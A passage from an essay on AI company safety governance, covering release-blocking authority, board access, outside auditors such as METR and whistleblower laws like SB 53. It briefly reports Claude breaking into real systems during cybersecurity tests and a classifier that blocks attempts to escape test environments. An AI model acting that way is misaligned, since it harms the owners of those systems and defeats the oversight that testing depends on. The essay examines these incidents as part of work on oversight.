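People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. Anthropic's August report discusses that risk and includes an updated threshold for it. Updating a threshold can be an improvement, especially when the old one no longer measures anything useful. But when a company sets, changes and applies its own threshold, a worried researcher has weaker support for a warning than a fuel minimum gives a pilot, unless the company also publishes how its models did under the old threshold.

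### Someone who can stop a release

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a first officer's power to call for a go-around is an alignment evaluation, introduced with GPT-6 Astra, that can block a model before employees start using it. That timing is sensible because a model can do damage inside a company before the public sees it. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

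Anthropic has automated part of the job with a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of the test environment during tests. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A tired reviewer therefore can't let the attempt proceed, although somebody still has to decide what to do afterward.

When a company names the person who can stop a release, rather than relying on a general process, a worried researcher knows whom to tell, and her concern passes through fewer people. If that person refuses to act, the refusal is recorded under their name. The company can still overrule a good warning, but the warning is less likely to be lost between departments. The authority does little good if the person's pay or promotion depends on launching on time.

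### A direct line to the board

The more people a concern passes through on its way to the board, the more likely it is to lose an important qualification. If a researcher's concern reaches the directors through four people, and each has an 80% chance of passing on its most important qualification, the directors will hear that qualification 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of the time. If the researcher instead writes to one director who briefs the others, the others will hear it 80% of the time. These figures are invented, and in practice a manager is probably more likely to pass on a qualification that the previous manager thought important, but a shorter chain would still help.

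Some directors are more independent than others. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust will elect most of Anthropic's board once the company goes public, and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. This weakens the financial motive to prefer good news, but it does not ensure that bad news reaches the board or that directors who are not engineers will recognize it. A message to the board should therefore include the evidence and what the researcher wants done, just as a first officer should give the fuel quantity when asking to land. Boards also meet too rarely to help with urgent problems, so direct access to the board complements the power to stop a release but can't replace it.

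### Outside auditors

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

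Outside scrutiny can help even before the reviewers read anything, because gathering records for them can uncover missed incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no others as serious. Nobody had softened a warning about the fourth case, because nobody had known about it. But an auditor who asks for the raw records gets around both softened warnings and unnoticed incidents,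 since nobody has summarized those records first.

People disagree about whether a hired auditor can be tough enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared center that houses some of those people.

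The comparison with bank supervisors is generous, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The evidence supports the charge of dependence less well. METR published the words "far from adequate" about a company that could have vetoed the review, which is much blunter than most first officers managed. But METR can only persuade, and a company can overrule an auditor's criticism however direct it is. The audits under the accord will prevent more softening if the auditors can publish their reservations alongside the rating and say when a redaction affects their conclusions.

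### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, protects certain employees of companies that build the most advanced models when they report concerns to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

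Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must tell the person who made the report each month what it is doing about it, and must brief its officers and directors at least every quarter. The monthly update works a little like a pilot's readback on the radio. An employee who learns that the company is treating her warning as a minor bug can correct the mistake, which she couldn't do if she heard nothing back.

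The law gives less protection to someone who is in doubt. A researcher who has only an odd result and a bad feeling may not know whether she has "reasonable cause", just as a first officer with a vague worry can't be sure that his question counts as "appropriate". The law also protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. The 2024 letter asked for a broad right to warn the public, which neither law gives employees.

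Congress has considered going further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors nationwide and bar companies from making them waive its protections by contract. It has apparently not passed either chamber. Three broader bills would create a federal regulator for advanced AI, but Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none was law as of December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators would be closer to bank supervisors than METR is, since the companies could not dismiss them. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.
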